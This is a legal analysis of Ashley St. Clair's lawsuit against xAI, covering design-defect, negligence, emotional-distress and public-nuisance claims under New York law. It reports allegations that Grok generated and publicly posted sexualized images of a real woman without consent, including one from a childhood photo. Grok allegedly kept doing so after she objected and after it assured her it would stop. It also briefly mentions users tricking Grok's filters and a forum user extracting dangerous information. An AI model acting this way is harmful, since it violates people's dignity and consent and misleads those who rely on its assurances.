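A plaintiff does not have to prove intent to win a design-defect claim, but this material could still help St. Clair. A company that advertises sexual images as a feature will have trouble describing a request for one as an unforeseeable misuse, or the lack of a filter as an oversight. Abdus-Salaam noted in *Hoover* that a manufacturer can be liable for a product it purposely built to work without a safety feature, even if someone else later disabled that feature.

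This evidence is limited because advertising adult content is different from advertising sexual images of people who have not consented to them, and because spicy mode belonged to Grok Imagine, while the images of St. Clair allegedly came from the Grok account on X. The Tennessee complaint cites a January *Wired* report that pictures made in the Grok app were far more explicit than those on X. xAI can use that report to distinguish the two tools, but St. Clair can use it to argue that xAI already had stricter settings on X and could have tightened them further.

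### The factors applied to an image checker

A checker that examines each edited picture before Grok posts it is probably the easiest safeguard to test against the *Voss* factors. It could compare the original photograph with the edited version and block the result if the edit sexualizes a real person. It would need both pictures because, from the edited version alone, it could not distinguish a holiday photograph from an edit that removed someone's clothes.

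The usefulness at issue is that of posting edited pictures unchecked, not that of Grok as a whole. People use image editors to restore family photographs, remove strangers from the background and make fun of politicians, and a checker would allow nearly all of these edits. It would slow users down a little and block some harmless pictures by mistake. It would also block sexual edits that users request of themselves, since software cannot tell from a photograph whether the person in it consented. If Copyleaks is right that the trend began with adult performers, some people did want those edits.

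**Likelihood of injury.** Rios cites a *New York Times* estimate that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days, or 41 percent, were probably sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate is about 65 percent, but it also includes men and children. Neither estimate measures how many of the people were real or had consented. Even if just 1 percent of the 1.8 million images showed a real person who had not consented, that would be 18,000 images in nine days.

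**Availability of a safer design.** OpenAI's classifiers show that a company could check finished images in 2025, and its later test results give some idea of how well such a system can work. OpenAI tested its 2.5 system with prompts designed to produce forbidden sexual images. The main model's safeguards blocked 89.1 percent of the results, 10.4 percent were acceptable images, and 0.52 percent were forbidden images that the system would have shown. The tested system is newer than any available in December 2025, and the sexual category covers more than edits of real people. OpenAI also warns that its automated labels may contain errors.

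**Keeping the product functional and reasonably priced.** A checker that blocked every picture would stop all the harmful ones but make the product useless. A jury therefore needs to know how many harmless pictures a checker blocks, and OpenAI's card does not give that number. The table below uses invented figures to show why it matters, assuming in each row that users ask Grok for 100,000 edits in a day. The moderate checker catches 95 percent of harmful images and wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless ones. The strict checker catches 99 percent and wrongly blocks 5 percent.

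| Invented example | Harmful images stopped | Harmful images posted | Harmless images blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day with 2,000 harmful images, moderate checker | 1,900 | 100 | 980 |
| Ordinary day with 2,000 harmful images, strict checker | 1,980 | 20 | 4,900 |
| Surge with 40,000 harmful images, moderate checker | 38,000 | 2,000 | 600 |

On the ordinary day, the moderate checker blocks about one harmless image for every two harmful ones. The strict checker blocks 80 more harmful images but also 3,920 more harmless ones, or 49 for each extra harmful image. During the surge, the moderate checker blocks about 63 harmful images for each harmless one. A jury could reasonably decide that Grok needed the moderate checker but not the strict one. It could also decide that the two errors are not equally serious, because someone whose holiday picture is blocked can use another editor,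 while a sexual image that strangers have copied may never disappear.

xAI could compare the checker to a safety device on a table saw. The New York Appellate Digest summarizes a ruling that a saw was not defective for lacking an interlock, which stops the blade from running unless the guard is in place, because an interlock makes the saw unusable for some cuts. A checker would likewise prevent some lawful edits. However, those cuts are part of a saw's ordinary work, and a checker could leave ordinary photo editing almost untouched. xAI could also have human reviewers look at the doubtful cases.

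St. Clair could not have prevented the images by using Grok carefully, because other people were using it. xAI might argue that she could have kept her photographs off a public network, but strangers can repost a picture after its subject has taken it down.

By January 2026, St. Clair knew what Grok could do. Knowing that a saw is dangerous counts against someone who keeps using it, but St. Clair's knowledge did not help her stop the images. She allegedly told both Grok and X that she objected and then saw more images of herself.

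xAI could recover the cost of checking pictures from its subscribers, while a victim has nobody to share her loss with. According to the Tennessee complaint, SuperGrok cost $30 a month and X Premium+ cost $40. If checking a picture cost a tenth of a cent, another invented figure, checking all 100,000 edits in the example would cost $100.

A narrower safeguard might be even easier to defend. After St. Clair complained, xAI could have stopped Grok from editing photographs posted by her account. This would not need face recognition and would block very few harmless pictures, though it would miss copies posted by other people. It also matches the promise that, according to TheWrap, she received from Grok. For images that appeared after that promise, xAI would have trouble arguing that this safeguard would have burdened other users too much.

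St. Clair would not have to prove that either safeguard would have caught every image. Voss's expert could not say for certain that a guard meeting the 45-degree standard would have prevented the injury, and the court still thought a jury should decide. Focusing on a missing checker also helps answer an argument that National Law Review expects AI developers to make. They may say that nobody can trace a model's output to a specific piece of programming, so no identifiable design decision can be called defective. But a checker is separate from the model, and somebody at xAI had to decide whether to install one.

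### Blaming the user

People Daily quotes Musk as saying that Grok "does not spontaneously generate images" and acts only on users' requests. This is xAI's simplest answer, and New York law gives it some support. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine and a worker injured his hand. The manufacturer knew what its customer was doing, but the Court of Appeals held that it was not liable because a manufacturer does not have to design "a product that is impossible to abuse".

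The defendants in *Hoover* relied on *Robinson* and lost. The employer in *Robinson* had disabled a working guard to suit itself, but the farmer in *Hoover* had removed a shield that was already useless, and there was evidence that a better-designed one would have survived ordinary farm work. The same distinction could divide the images of St. Clair into two groups. Users who made a plain request and received a sexualized picture did not bypass anything, while those who deliberately tricked a working filter are more like the employer in *Robinson*, though St. Clair could still argue that the filter was badly designed. xAI's records of the requests should show which images belong in which group.

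A jury that finds xAI liable could still assign some of the fault to users. The *Hoover* jury assigned 35 percent to the digger's distributor, 30 percent to its manufacturer and 30 percent to the farmer, with the rest split between the stepfather and the dealer. Judge Robert Smith argued in dissent that anyone who ignored who could pay would hold the farmer responsible. Some jurors may take the same view of a user who asks an AI to undress a stranger.

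### Lawful uses and terms of service

xAI can also argue that a safer Grok would be a less useful one. Smith's separate opinion in *Chow* said that a plaintiff must show that the safer version would be just as useful, and cited *Adamo v. Brown & Williamson* (2008). In that case, smokers claimed that cigarette companies should have sold only low-tar cigarettes. The Court of Appeals rejected the claim because the plaintiffs had not shown that smokers would find those cigarettes as satisfying. xAI could say the same about users who like Grok because it refuses so little.

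Such a preference may be real. Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms representing the Tennessee girls, says their amended complaint accuses another developer, Stability AI, of removing safety restrictions after a safer model proved less popular. But smokers were harmed by the product they enjoyed, whereas the pictures Grok's users got harmed St. Clair. A court is unlikely to treat the enjoyment of harassing someone as a benefit that a safer design must preserve. Preserving lawful adult content is a more serious consideration, so a checker limited to photographs of real people is easier to justify than a ban on all sexual images.

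New York also has an exception for optional safety equipment, which xAI might try to use if safer settings were available and users did not choose them. Wilson Elser's *The NY Court of Appeals Addresses Optional Safety Equipment* (2019) lists three conditions. The buyer must know about the product and the optional feature, the product must be reasonably safe without that feature in some normal uses, and the buyer must be able to weigh the risks of going without it. The exception, which makes sense for a business that knows where it will use a machine, makes little sense for someone who wants to humiliate a stranger and so has every reason to leave the safeguard off.

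Terms of service that forbid nonconsensual images will not protect xAI on their own. The digger in *Hoover* carried stickers with instructions to keep every shield in place, and the defendants still lost. In *Chow*, a restaurant worker lost the sight in one eye after using a pure-lye drain cleaner in a way its label warned against. Lippman wrote that a product can be so dangerous, and its misuse so foreseeable, that a jury could find the design defective despite adequate warnings. He asked whether it was reasonable to sell lye to ordinary people as a drain cleaner. xAI's rules may even help St. Clair, because a company that prohibits a specific misuse has evidently foreseen it.

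### What the January restrictions can prove

Because the case is in federal court, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence limits how St. Clair can use the paywall of 8 January and the block on revealing edits that X announced on 14 January. She cannot use these changes to prove negligence, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning, because the rule covers later measures that would have made an earlier injury less likely. The rule exists partly because companies might hesitate to fix a dangerous product if a jury could treat the repair as an admission of fault.

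St. Clair could use the changes to show that a safeguard was feasible, but only if xAI disputes that. If an xAI engineer testified that no filter could recognize a sexualized edit, the judge could let jurors hear that X announced a block on such edits within weeks of the surge. If xAI admitted that a filter was possible, the judge would probably exclude the evidence, but St. Clair would no longer have to prove feasibility, which *Voss* requires. xAI may concede that it could have built a filter but argue that the filter would have blocked too many harmless pictures. Courts disagree on whether this kind of argument puts feasibility in dispute.

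The timing of each image also matters, because the rule covers only measures taken after the injury. Both restrictions came after the images from 2025 and the first week of January. St. Clair says that people were still producing images of her outside X in late January. The restrictions were part of Grok's design by then, so for those images she can argue that the design was defective because the restrictions did not cover the website and app.

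X said that limiting the tool to paid accounts would improve accountability, but the paywall did not change what the software would produce. Rios cites researchers who estimated that Grok was still making about 1,500 sexualized deepfakes an hour on 9 January. The block on revealing edits is better evidence of a safer design, but it shows only that xAI was prepared to announce such a block, not that the block worked well or allowed harmless edits. Rule 407 does not exclude what another company did before the injury, so it does not bar evidence that OpenAI has used classifiers since March 2025.

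### An image that breaks the maker's own rules

The manufacturing claim requires a product that departed from its own design, like one cracked bottle in a batch of sound ones. St. Clair could argue that xAI designed Grok to refuse nonconsensual images, so every such image of her was a malfunction. X says it has zero tolerance for nonconsensual nudity, and Musk says Grok refuses illegal requests. xAI would strengthen her argument by repeating those statements in court.

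Terms of service set rules for users, but the design determines what the software will do. If xAI's instructions put no restrictions on adult sexual content, as Rios alleges, the design may have allowed sexualized pictures of adults. The large number of images also makes an isolated mistake unlikely. Rios pleads a manufacturing defect as an alternative to the design claim, but she describes the defect as Grok's ability to create and publish sexualized deepfakes. Every copy of Grok would share that ability, so this is a complaint about the design.

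A more inventive argument would treat each picture as a separate item from a production line. Image generators vary their output, and a system might refuse a request several times and then comply. The one picture that breaks the rules would then be a manufacturing defect, like a cracked bottle. But this argument makes the picture itself the product, and courts are much less willing to treat images as products than they are to treat software tools as products.

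The manufacturing claim fits better with the picture allegedly made from a photograph of St. Clair at 14. The plaintiffs in both class actions acknowledge that Grok had an instruction against child sexual abuse material. If that instruction covered the picture, Grok departed from its design. xAI may argue that the instruction did not cover an image of a child in swimwear. Discovery could also reveal an ordinary technical fault, such as an update that switched off a filter on X. Without such evidence, the claim is mainly a fallback in case of a finding that xAI designed Grok to refuse such requests.

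### Whom a warning would protect

A failure-to-warn claim requires proof that an adequate warning would have prevented the harm. Most warnings are for people who might hurt themselves by accident, but the people who requested images of St. Clair knew what they would get and wanted it. A notice that the picture might be illegal and that xAI keeps records could have deterred some of them, but she would have to show that it would have stopped the particular strangers who targeted her.

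A warning to St. Clair herself would not have helped much either. If xAI had told every X user that strangers could sexualize their photographs, she could have deleted hers or made her account private, but she could not have recalled copies that other people already had. She also learned of the danger from the earliest images, and later ones followed anyway.

The promise she says she received gives her a better argument. If X or Grok assured her that nobody would alter her images without her consent, and xAI had no way to keep that promise, an honest answer might have led her to lock her account or go to court sooner. This argument is plausible, but it covers only the images that appeared after the promise.

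A visible label on each picture could have warned viewers that it was fake. Rios's client says that the picture of her had no label and that she feared her employer would believe it was real. A label would have helped St. Clair less, since most viewers can already see where a picture came from when Grok's own account posts it in a reply, at least until someone copies it elsewhere. A label also would not have made the image less humiliating.

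St. Clair's failure-to-warn claim may also face a legal obstacle, because courts can be more reluctant to require warnings for people who never use a product. Justia summarizes a Maryland case in which a worker's relative was exposed to asbestos dust brought home from work. Maryland's highest court held that she could claim a design defect without proving that the manufacturer owed her a duty, but would have had to prove a duty to claim failure to warn. The ruling does not bind a court applying New York law, but St. Clair's design-defect and failure-to-warn claims could differ in a similar way.

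### Why the design claim fits best

The design claim fits St. Clair's allegations best. In *Hoover*, the trial judge dismissed the manufacturing and warning claims before trial, and the girl won on design alone. In *Chow*, the lower courts dismissed the warning claim because the label was explicit, but the Court of Appeals revived the design claim. In both New York cases, the people using the product had been told about the danger, but a safer design might have prevented the injury even if everyone ignored the warnings. Similarly, Grok allegedly did what its users asked, and a checker could have protected St. Clair whether or not those users read the rules.

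She will need good evidence of a safer design, especially now that xAI has moved the case to federal court. The lye sellers in *Chow* failed to get the design claim dismissed because New York's state courts require a defendant seeking summary judgment to produce evidence first, and the sellers had produced none. Smith noted that the result would probably have been different in federal court, where a defendant can instead point to gaps in the plaintiff's evidence. Texas, where xAI wants the dispute heard, has its own rule requiring a safer alternative design.

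Smith also thought that the plaintiff's expert in *Chow* had made a serious omission. The expert recommended a weaker lye solution and admitted that it would take "somewhat longer" to clear a drain, but did not say how much longer. St. Clair would have the same problem if her expert recommended an image checker for Grok without measuring how many harmless pictures it would block.

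## Negligence and emotional distress

St. Clair alleges that xAI was negligent both in enabling users to create the images and in doing too little to limit them after she objected, according to NBC News Clone's *Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children*. A jury would consider what the company knew, what it did with that knowledge and how it treated her once she complained, and could hold xAI liable for decisions that had little to do with Grok's design. A separate count accuses the company of intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires much worse behaviour than carelessness.

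### The four elements

To prove negligence, St. Clair must show that xAI had a legal duty to take reasonable care to protect her, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused her injury, and that the law compensates injuries of that kind. A driver who speeds through a red light and hits nobody has breached a duty but owes no damages. The judge decides whether a duty exists, and the jury usually decides the rest.

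A negligent-design claim alleges that the company was careless in planning its product. Jurors assume the company knew of the defect under the strict-liability test in *Voss*, but in negligence they consider what a careful company in xAI's position would have known and what it would have done about it.

Even so, the negligence and design-defect claims overlap, since both involve weighing a danger against the burden of avoiding it. In *Denny v. Ford Motor Co.* (1995), a case about a Ford Bronco that rolled over, the New York Court of Appeals acknowledged that its test for design defects is close to negligence. A jury that finds Grok's design reasonably safe would probably reject a claim of negligent design too. Negligence is more useful to St. Clair for conduct that the design claim does not cover, such as X's response to her reports.

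### Whether xAI owed her a duty

New York courts are reluctant to hold a company liable for what other people do with its product. In *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001), victims of gun violence and their relatives accused manufacturers of distributing handguns so carelessly that they supplied an illegal market. One plaintiff, Stephen Fox, was permanently disabled when a friend shot him with a gun that was never recovered. A federal jury valued the injuries to Fox and his mother at $4 million and found three manufacturers liable for about $522,000 of that, based on their shares of the national handgun market. A federal appeals court then asked the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, whether the manufacturers had owed the plaintiffs a duty of care in marketing and distributing their guns, and it answered that they had not.

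Judge Wesley explained that foreseeable harm alone does not create a duty. The defendant must owe the duty to the injured person, not to society in general, and usually has no duty to control other people even when it could. Exceptions apply if the defendant actually controls the wrongdoer, as an employer controls an employee, or has a relationship with the victim that calls for protection, as a railway has with its passengers. Requiring such a relationship keeps the number of possible plaintiffs small. In an earlier case, an attacker dragged a passerby off the street into a housing project with broken door locks. The court held that the owner owed her no duty, because such a duty would have extended to millions of pedestrians.

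xAI can argue that Grok's users are third parties like Fox's friend, and that anyone with a photograph online could sue. It can also cite *Forni v. Ferguson*, which rejected claims against gun manufacturers over the 1993 Long Island Rail Road shooting. The court said that the manufacturers "certainly had no control over the criminal conduct of a third party".

But xAI was much closer to the injury than a gun manufacturer is. A handgun passes through a distributor and a shop, and often through several later owners or a thief, before someone fires it at a victim. Grok allegedly made the images of St. Clair and posted them. The Tennessee girls' *Class Action Complaint* alleges that an image model carries out every step of turning a request into a picture, and that the user controls none of them after typing the request. St. Clair can therefore argue that she is asking xAI to control its own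 software and account, not strangers.

Wesley also did not rule out claims about defective products. He distinguished cases in which a manufacturer had left out a safety feature, and said the problem with the handguns was that "they work too well". St. Clair alleges that Grok lacked a safety feature. xAI could hardly argue that Grok worked too well, because that would imply Grok was supposed to make these pictures.

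xAI could also find out more about how its product was used than the gun manufacturers could. The plaintiffs' experts in *Hamilton* suggested that manufacturers could identify corrupt dealers from the government's requests to trace guns used in crimes. But the government did not tell manufacturers why it wanted a trace or what the trace showed, and Wesley concluded that investigating dealers was neither feasible nor appropriate for them. xAI receives every request made to Grok, along with the photograph and the name of the account that sent it.

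The Appellate Division, Fourth Department, reached a different result in a later gun case, *Williams v Beemiller, Inc* (2013), because of what the defendants allegedly knew. The plaintiffs alleged that the defendants had knowingly supplied a trafficking ring with 140 handguns, 87 of them in a single transaction, and that someone had shot Daniel Williams with one of those guns. The court held that these allegations made the defendants "a direct link in the causal chain" and that the negligence claim was legally valid.

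This reasoning applies best to images that Grok made after St. Clair had objected, because by then she was a specific person whose problem xAI knew about. Before that, she was one of a vast number of people whose photographs someone might upload, the kind of unlimited group that worried Wesley. A judge who wanted to keep the duty narrow could limit it to people who have told xAI that they object.

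St. Clair could also argue that xAI owed her a duty because she was a customer. The Independent's *Ashley St. Clair sues Elon Musk’s xAI* reports her allegation that she had paid for an annual Premium subscription in August. But relying on the subscription would draw attention to the terms of service, which xAI says require her to sue in Texas. It would be safer for her to base the duty on xAI's making and posting the images, since that duty would equally protect someone who has never had an account.

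Finally, Wesley said courts should be cautious about new theories of liability while the country was debating how to stop illegal gun sales. xAI can make the same argument about deepfakes. However, the *Hamilton* plaintiffs wanted the courts to reorganize a national system of licensed gun sales, while St. Clair seeks damages for one company's handling of pictures of one person.

### Before and after her reports

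A company breaches its duty when it takes less care than a reasonable company would in the same position. Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court in New York expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A company should take a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. New York juries do not have to use the formula, but it helps explain why St. Clair's reports matter.

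Suppose, using invented figures, that blocking edits of one person's photographs takes $20 of an employee's time and that a wave of sexualized images does $50,000 in harm. If an ordinary user has a one in 10,000 chance of becoming a target, the expected loss is $5, and xAI could reasonably decide not to set up an individual block. Once strangers are already making such images of someone, the chance of more might be nine in ten, which raises the expected loss to $45,000 and makes the $20 block clearly worthwhile.

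For images made before she complained, St. Clair has to show that xAI was careless with everyone's photographs. xAI advertised Grok's "spicy" mode, which is useful evidence that it could see the danger. Outsiders had also criticized Grok's safeguards. *Grok, Garcia, and Liability for Rogue AI*, a law journal post from August 2025, concluded that Grok "still seemingly has few internal guardrails" after a contributor to the online forum LessWrong easily obtained dangerous information about weapons and self-harm from Grok. That warning concerned Grok's text, so it is weak evidence that xAI should have expected trouble with photographs.

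The allegations about what happened after she complained are more specific. According to The Independent, much of the material stayed on Grok's account for more than seven days. The Tennessee plaintiffs call a 48-hour limit standard. X also allegedly left the images up while reducing the visibility of her account and putting warnings about nudity, violence or hateful symbols on her own replies to Grok.

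If this is true, X's moderation system detected unsuitable content in the thread and then acted against the wrong person. There may be an innocent explanation, such as an automatic label applied because her replies displayed the picture she was complaining about. A jury could still find that a careful company would have noticed the mistake.

It is unclear how long xAI had to respond, because the reports disagree by a year. The Independent says that, according to the complaint, St. Clair discovered the first image around 4 January 2025. Delouya and Gold place the events in January 2026. Newsday says the images began appearing "last year", which could mean any time in 2025. The 2026 date fits the other facts better, since the surge in public edits began in late December 2025, and "2025" could easily be a typo in a document written in the first days of a new year.

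The date of the first image affects how careless xAI looks. If it appeared in January 2025, the company had a year's warning. If it appeared in January 2026, St. Clair sued 11 days after finding it, and X announced its block on edits that put people in revealing clothing the day before she sued, which xAI could present as a quick response. Rule 407 limits St. Clair's use of the new restrictions as evidence, but it does not stop xAI from citing them to show that it took care.

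### Whether Grok's assurance bound xAI

When St. Clair objected publicly, Grok replied that the image was meant as a joke and that it would not use or change her pictures again without her clear permission, according to Business Standard (2026). The complaint calls this assurance "a lie", but a lie requires an intention to deceive, which would be hard to prove of a chatbot. St. Clair has a better chance of showing that the reply committed xAI to protecting her.

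Under New York law, a person who volunteers to help someone can take on a duty to do it carefully, known as an assumed duty. Failing to take that care is called negligent undertaking. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote in *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928) that the principle applies even to people who act for free. But a promise alone is rarely enough to create the duty. In *Heard v. City of New York* (1993), a lifeguard told swimmers to get off a jetty, then gave in when one of them asked for a last dive, and the man was badly hurt. The Court of Appeals found no assumed duty because the lifeguard's actions had not left the man more vulnerable than doing nothing would have.

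xAI may still be responsible for the assurance even though a chatbot wrote it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable for wrong advice about bereavement fares from its website's chatbot, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision has no authority in New York, but a court there could reason similarly about an official account that answers the public under xAI's brand.

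Air Canada's customer had bought tickets because of the advice, so the mistake had clearly cost him money. St. Clair would have to show that she relied on Grok's assurance in a similar way, for example by putting off a lawsuit. If the first image appeared in January 2026, she had only a few days to rely on it. Newsday reports that X found no violation before Grok gave the assurance. If the finding came afterward instead, she would also have learned quickly that she could not count on what Grok had told her.

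xAI has two further answers. It can argue that it never started protecting her, so it had no undertaking to carry out carelessly, only a statement that a program had generated. It can also say that people know chatbots make things up. That may be true, but it would be an awkward thing for the company to tell a jury about its own product.

The Tennessee plaintiffs plead negligent undertaking as a separate count. The reported list of St. Clair's counts does not include it, so she would have to raise it within her general negligence claim. Her exchange with Grok is probably more useful as evidence of notice. People Daily quotes her allegation that "Grok and xAI also had explicit knowledge" that she did not consent, because she had asked for the images' removal. Telling Grok may not count as telling xAI, because a company normally knows what its employees and agents know, and perhaps no employee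 read what she wrote to the chatbot. Her reports to X are better evidence, because X had a process for handling them and sent her a decision.

### The user's request as a cause

St. Clair must also show that reasonable care would have prevented her injury. xAI could argue that people determined to harass her would have used another undressing tool, but this argument at most reduces the harm for which xAI is responsible, because another tool would not have posted the results from Grok's account in a public thread.

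A defendant can also argue that someone else's act broke the chain of causation between its carelessness and the injury. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting Corp* (1980), a driver who had not taken his medication on time had an epileptic seizure and drove into a roadside excavation, hitting Harold Derdiarian, who was working there. The site's contractor blamed the driver. The New York Court of Appeals, in an opinion by Chief Judge Cooke, held that another person's act does not automatically break the chain. The contractor remained liable if the act was "a normal or foreseeable consequence of the situation" that its negligence had created. A contractor who leaves a roadside excavation unguarded should expect that a car may drive into it, whatever the driver's reason.

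Some intervening acts break the chain of causation. In one case, the New York Court of Appeals dismissed an injury claim because a third party had supplied an ill-fitting replacement wheelchair, an act that "did not flow from" the defendant's original negligence. In *Litts v Best Kingston Gen. Rental*, a New York case about a man hurt while clearing a jammed chipper, the court said the defendant must show that the intervening act was extraordinary and unforeseeable.

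Requests for sexualized edits were not extraordinary by January 2026, when they may have accounted for a large share of Grok's posts. Users made these requests deliberately, whereas the driver in *Derdiarian* lost control of his car. But a deliberate act does not break the causal chain if the defendant should have guarded against that act. The Court of Appeals applied that rule in *Kush v. City of Buffalo* (1983), after teenagers stole chemicals that a school had not secured and an eight-year-old boy suffered burns. A filter against sexualized edits exists to stop people who ask for them, so xAI cannot easily call those people an unforeseeable cause.

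Calling the request an intervening act is also slightly misleading, because it came before Grok generated and posted the picture, so xAI's own software took the last step before the injury. The term better fits people who saved an image of St. Clair and shared it elsewhere, although it is easy to foresee that people will copy a sensational picture from a public thread.

Users' share of the fault could still reduce what xAI has to pay. Under Article 16 of New York's civil practice rules, a defendant with half the fault or less usually pays only its own share of non-economic losses such as emotional distress. In *Chianese v. Meier* (2002), the Court of Appeals allowed a jury to divide fault between a negligent landlord and a criminal who had attacked a woman in the building. If a jury valued St. Clair's distress at $1 million and put 40 percent of the fault on xAI and 60 percent on users, xAI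 would owe $400,000.

Some exceptions could help St. Clair. The jury cannot count the fault of absent people if she proves that she could not bring them into the case despite a diligent effort, and some anonymous users may be impossible to trace. Article 16 also does not protect a defendant that acted with reckless disregard for the safety of others.

### Distress without physical injury

Damage may be the hardest element of negligence for St. Clair to prove. Her reported injuries are mainly emotional, and courts have long worried that claims for distress alone are easy to invent and hard to limit. New York generally allows such a claim if the defendant breached a duty it owed directly to the plaintiff and the circumstances guarantee that the distress is genuine. Usually this means that the defendant's carelessness put the plaintiff in physical danger or made her fear for her safety.

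Courts have occasionally accepted other guarantees that distress is genuine. In *Johnson v. State of New York* (1975), a state hospital mistakenly told a family that a patient had died, and the Court of Appeals let the patient's daughter recover for her distress. Nobody had been in danger, but the court had no reason to doubt that such news would be devastating.

New York courts have disagreed about whether negligent infliction of emotional distress requires extreme and outrageous conduct. The Appellate Division's Second Department, which covers Brooklyn, Queens and several suburban counties, rejected the requirement in *Taggart v. Costabile* (2015), and the First Department, which covers Manhattan and the Bronx, did the same in *Brown v. New York Design Center* (2023). Many decisions, including some from other parts of the state and from federal judges, had required such conduct, though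 the requirement makes little sense for a tort based on carelessness. A federal judge in Manhattan would usually give the *Taggart* and *Brown* rulings considerable weight, but the New York Court of Appeals would be free to disagree with them.

The Tennessee plaintiffs plead both negligent and intentional infliction of emotional distress. St. Clair's reported counts include only the intentional tort, but the rules on emotional harm will probably apply to her ordinary negligence claim too, because she wants compensation for distress. Her fear of the people who view the images could meet the usual requirement if she believes they will attack her. She can also compare the images to the false news in *Johnson*, since almost anyone would be distressed to find strangers looking at sexual pictures of them. xAI can reply that the pictures did not put her in physical danger and that courts have made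 few exceptions like *Johnson*.

### What counts as outrageous

Intentional infliction of emotional distress does not require a physical injury or physical danger. *Intentional Infliction of Emotional Distress* (2016), a post on a lawyer's blog, quotes the four elements that the Court of Appeals listed in *Howell v. New York Post* (1993) and repeated in *Chanko v. American Broadcasting* (2016):

1. Extreme and outrageous conduct.
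2. An intention to cause severe emotional distress, or disregard of a substantial probability of causing it.
3. A causal connection between the conduct and the injury.
4. Severe emotional distress.

Most claims fail on the first element, outrageous conduct. According to a ruling quoted in the New York Appellate Digest, this requirement serves to filter out "petty and trivial complaints" and ensure that the plaintiff's distress is genuine. In one case, a *New York Post* photographer trespassed on the grounds of a private psychiatric hospital and took a picture of Pamela Howell, a patient there. The newspaper put it on the front page because she was walking with Hedda Nussbaum, who was connected to a notorious child-killing case. The Court of Appeals ruled against Howell and noted that every such claim it had considered had failed because the conduct was not outrageous enough.

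*Chanko* is an even harder precedent for St. Clair. Justia's *Chanko v. American Broadcasting Cos* (2016) explains that ABC News employees filmed a man's treatment and death in a New York emergency room without consent, and ABC later broadcast part of the footage. The state cited the hospital for violating the man's privacy, according to the lawyer Patrick McCormick. The family could sue the hospital and the doctor for breach of confidentiality, but the New York Appellate Digest reports that the court did not consider the filming and broadcast outrageous enough for the emotional-distress claim.

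xAI can ask why a fake swimwear picture should qualify if broadcasting a man's death did not. St. Clair can answer that ABC and the *Post* showed real events as part of a documentary and a news story. Grok allegedly invented sexual images of a recognizable woman, including one based on a photograph of her as a child and one that covered a Jewish woman's swimwear with swastikas. It also allegedly kept doing so after she objected. The complaint uses the legal formula, calling xAI's conduct "utterly intolerable in a civilized society", but the outcome will depend on the facts alleged.

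A more helpful precedent is *Turley v. ISG Lackawanna* (2014), in which the federal appeals court that covers New York upheld a verdict for a Black steelworker. Co-workers had racially abused Elijah Turley for more than three years while managers knew and failed to stop it. The case shows that a company can be liable for tolerating other people's harassment. However, an employer has more control over its staff than X has over its users, and Turley's abuse lasted much longer than St. Clair's if the images of her began appearing in January 2026.

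Removing St. Clair's subscription and income would probably not be outrageous on its own, since companies often suspend accounts. But it could be part of a pattern in which she complained, X punished her and the images continued. Reports differ on what the retaliation involved. Baldocchi quotes an allegation that the defendants retaliated partly by "generating multitudes more" images of her, while Newsday describes the platform as continuing to allow them. Creating sexual images of a woman because she had complained would be outrageous by almost any standard. However, the requests described in news reports came from users, and St. Clair would need evidence that someone at xAI was behind the later images.

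She may also have missed the deadline to sue for intentional infliction of emotional distress over the first image. New York allows one year for that claim, compared with three for negligence. If she found the image on 4 January 2025, the deadline passed 11 days before she sued. Her claim over the images from January 2026 would still be in time, and courts sometimes treat continuing harassment as a single wrong and count the year from the last act.

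Severe distress should be easier to prove. In a statement attached to the lawsuit, which Newsday quotes, St. Clair wrote that she felt "like this nightmare will never stop" while Grok kept generating images of her. New York courts often expect medical evidence by the summary judgment stage, so she may also need a doctor or therapist to testify.

### Proving xAI's state of mind

To prove negligence, St. Clair only has to show that a careful company would have recognized the danger and done more. To prove intentional infliction of emotional distress, she has to show that people at xAI wanted to cause her severe distress, or knew that it was very likely and went ahead anyway. TheWrap quotes her allegation that the company chose to "willfully turn a blind eye and even celebrate" sexual exploitation. Turning a blind eye could count as disregarding the risk, but she would need evidence of what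 particular people knew.

Evidence that executives knew Grok was undressing other women would help St. Clair, but xAI could say they had never heard about the images of her. She could use her reports to rebut that only if someone with the power to act on them had read them. If software rejected her reports automatically, that would suggest poor moderation rather than recklessness, unless managers knew it was rejecting valid complaints. The most useful records would show who reviewed her reports, whether anyone proposed blocking edits of her photographs, and why xAI did not block them.

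The retaliation claim depends on similar evidence. X's records should show whether an employee or an automatic rule removed her subscription, and how soon after her complaints it happened. If the warning labels on her replies triggered the penalties automatically, a motive would be difficult to prove. Her lawyers have an obvious argument that the company wanted to punish her because of her dispute with Musk, but the dispute does not prove that he or anyone else gave an order about her account.

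State of mind also affects how much money she could receive. The Independent reports that St. Clair is asking for punitive damages, which are awarded in addition to compensation to punish the defendant. In *Loughry v. Lincoln First Bank* (1986), the Court of Appeals held that an employer owes punitive damages for an employee's wrongdoing only if a senior manager took part in it, authorized it or approved of it. A moderator who wrongly rejected her report would not be senior enough, but an executive who read it and told staff to leave Grok unchanged might be.

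## Public nuisance

St. Clair's product and negligence claims concern harm to her, but her public nuisance claim also requires interference with a right held by the public at large, such as health, safety or comfort. A private person can sue over a public nuisance only if she suffered a special injury, meaning harm different in kind from the public's. St. Clair's lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, told CNN that xAI "is a public nuisance" because it manufactures sexual images of girls and women without their consent.

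The public nuisance claim could help St. Clair because it does not require Grok to be a product or her injury to be physical. New York courts have let commercial fishers sue over lost income alone.

### From blocked roads to social media

In *Copart Industries, Inc. v. Consolidated Edison Co. of New York, Inc.* (1977), Judge Cooke traced nuisance law to twelfth-century England, where people could sue over indirect damage to their land. A separate rule made it a crime to infringe a right of the Crown or the general public, for example by blocking a highway or fouling a river. At first only the authorities could act against that kind of nuisance.

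In an English case from 1536, Justice Fitzherbert explained when a private person could also sue over a public nuisance. If someone digs a ditch across a highway, every traveller suffers the same inconvenience, and the Crown should deal with it. But a man who rides into the ditch at night and gets hurt has suffered more than the other travellers, and he can sue.

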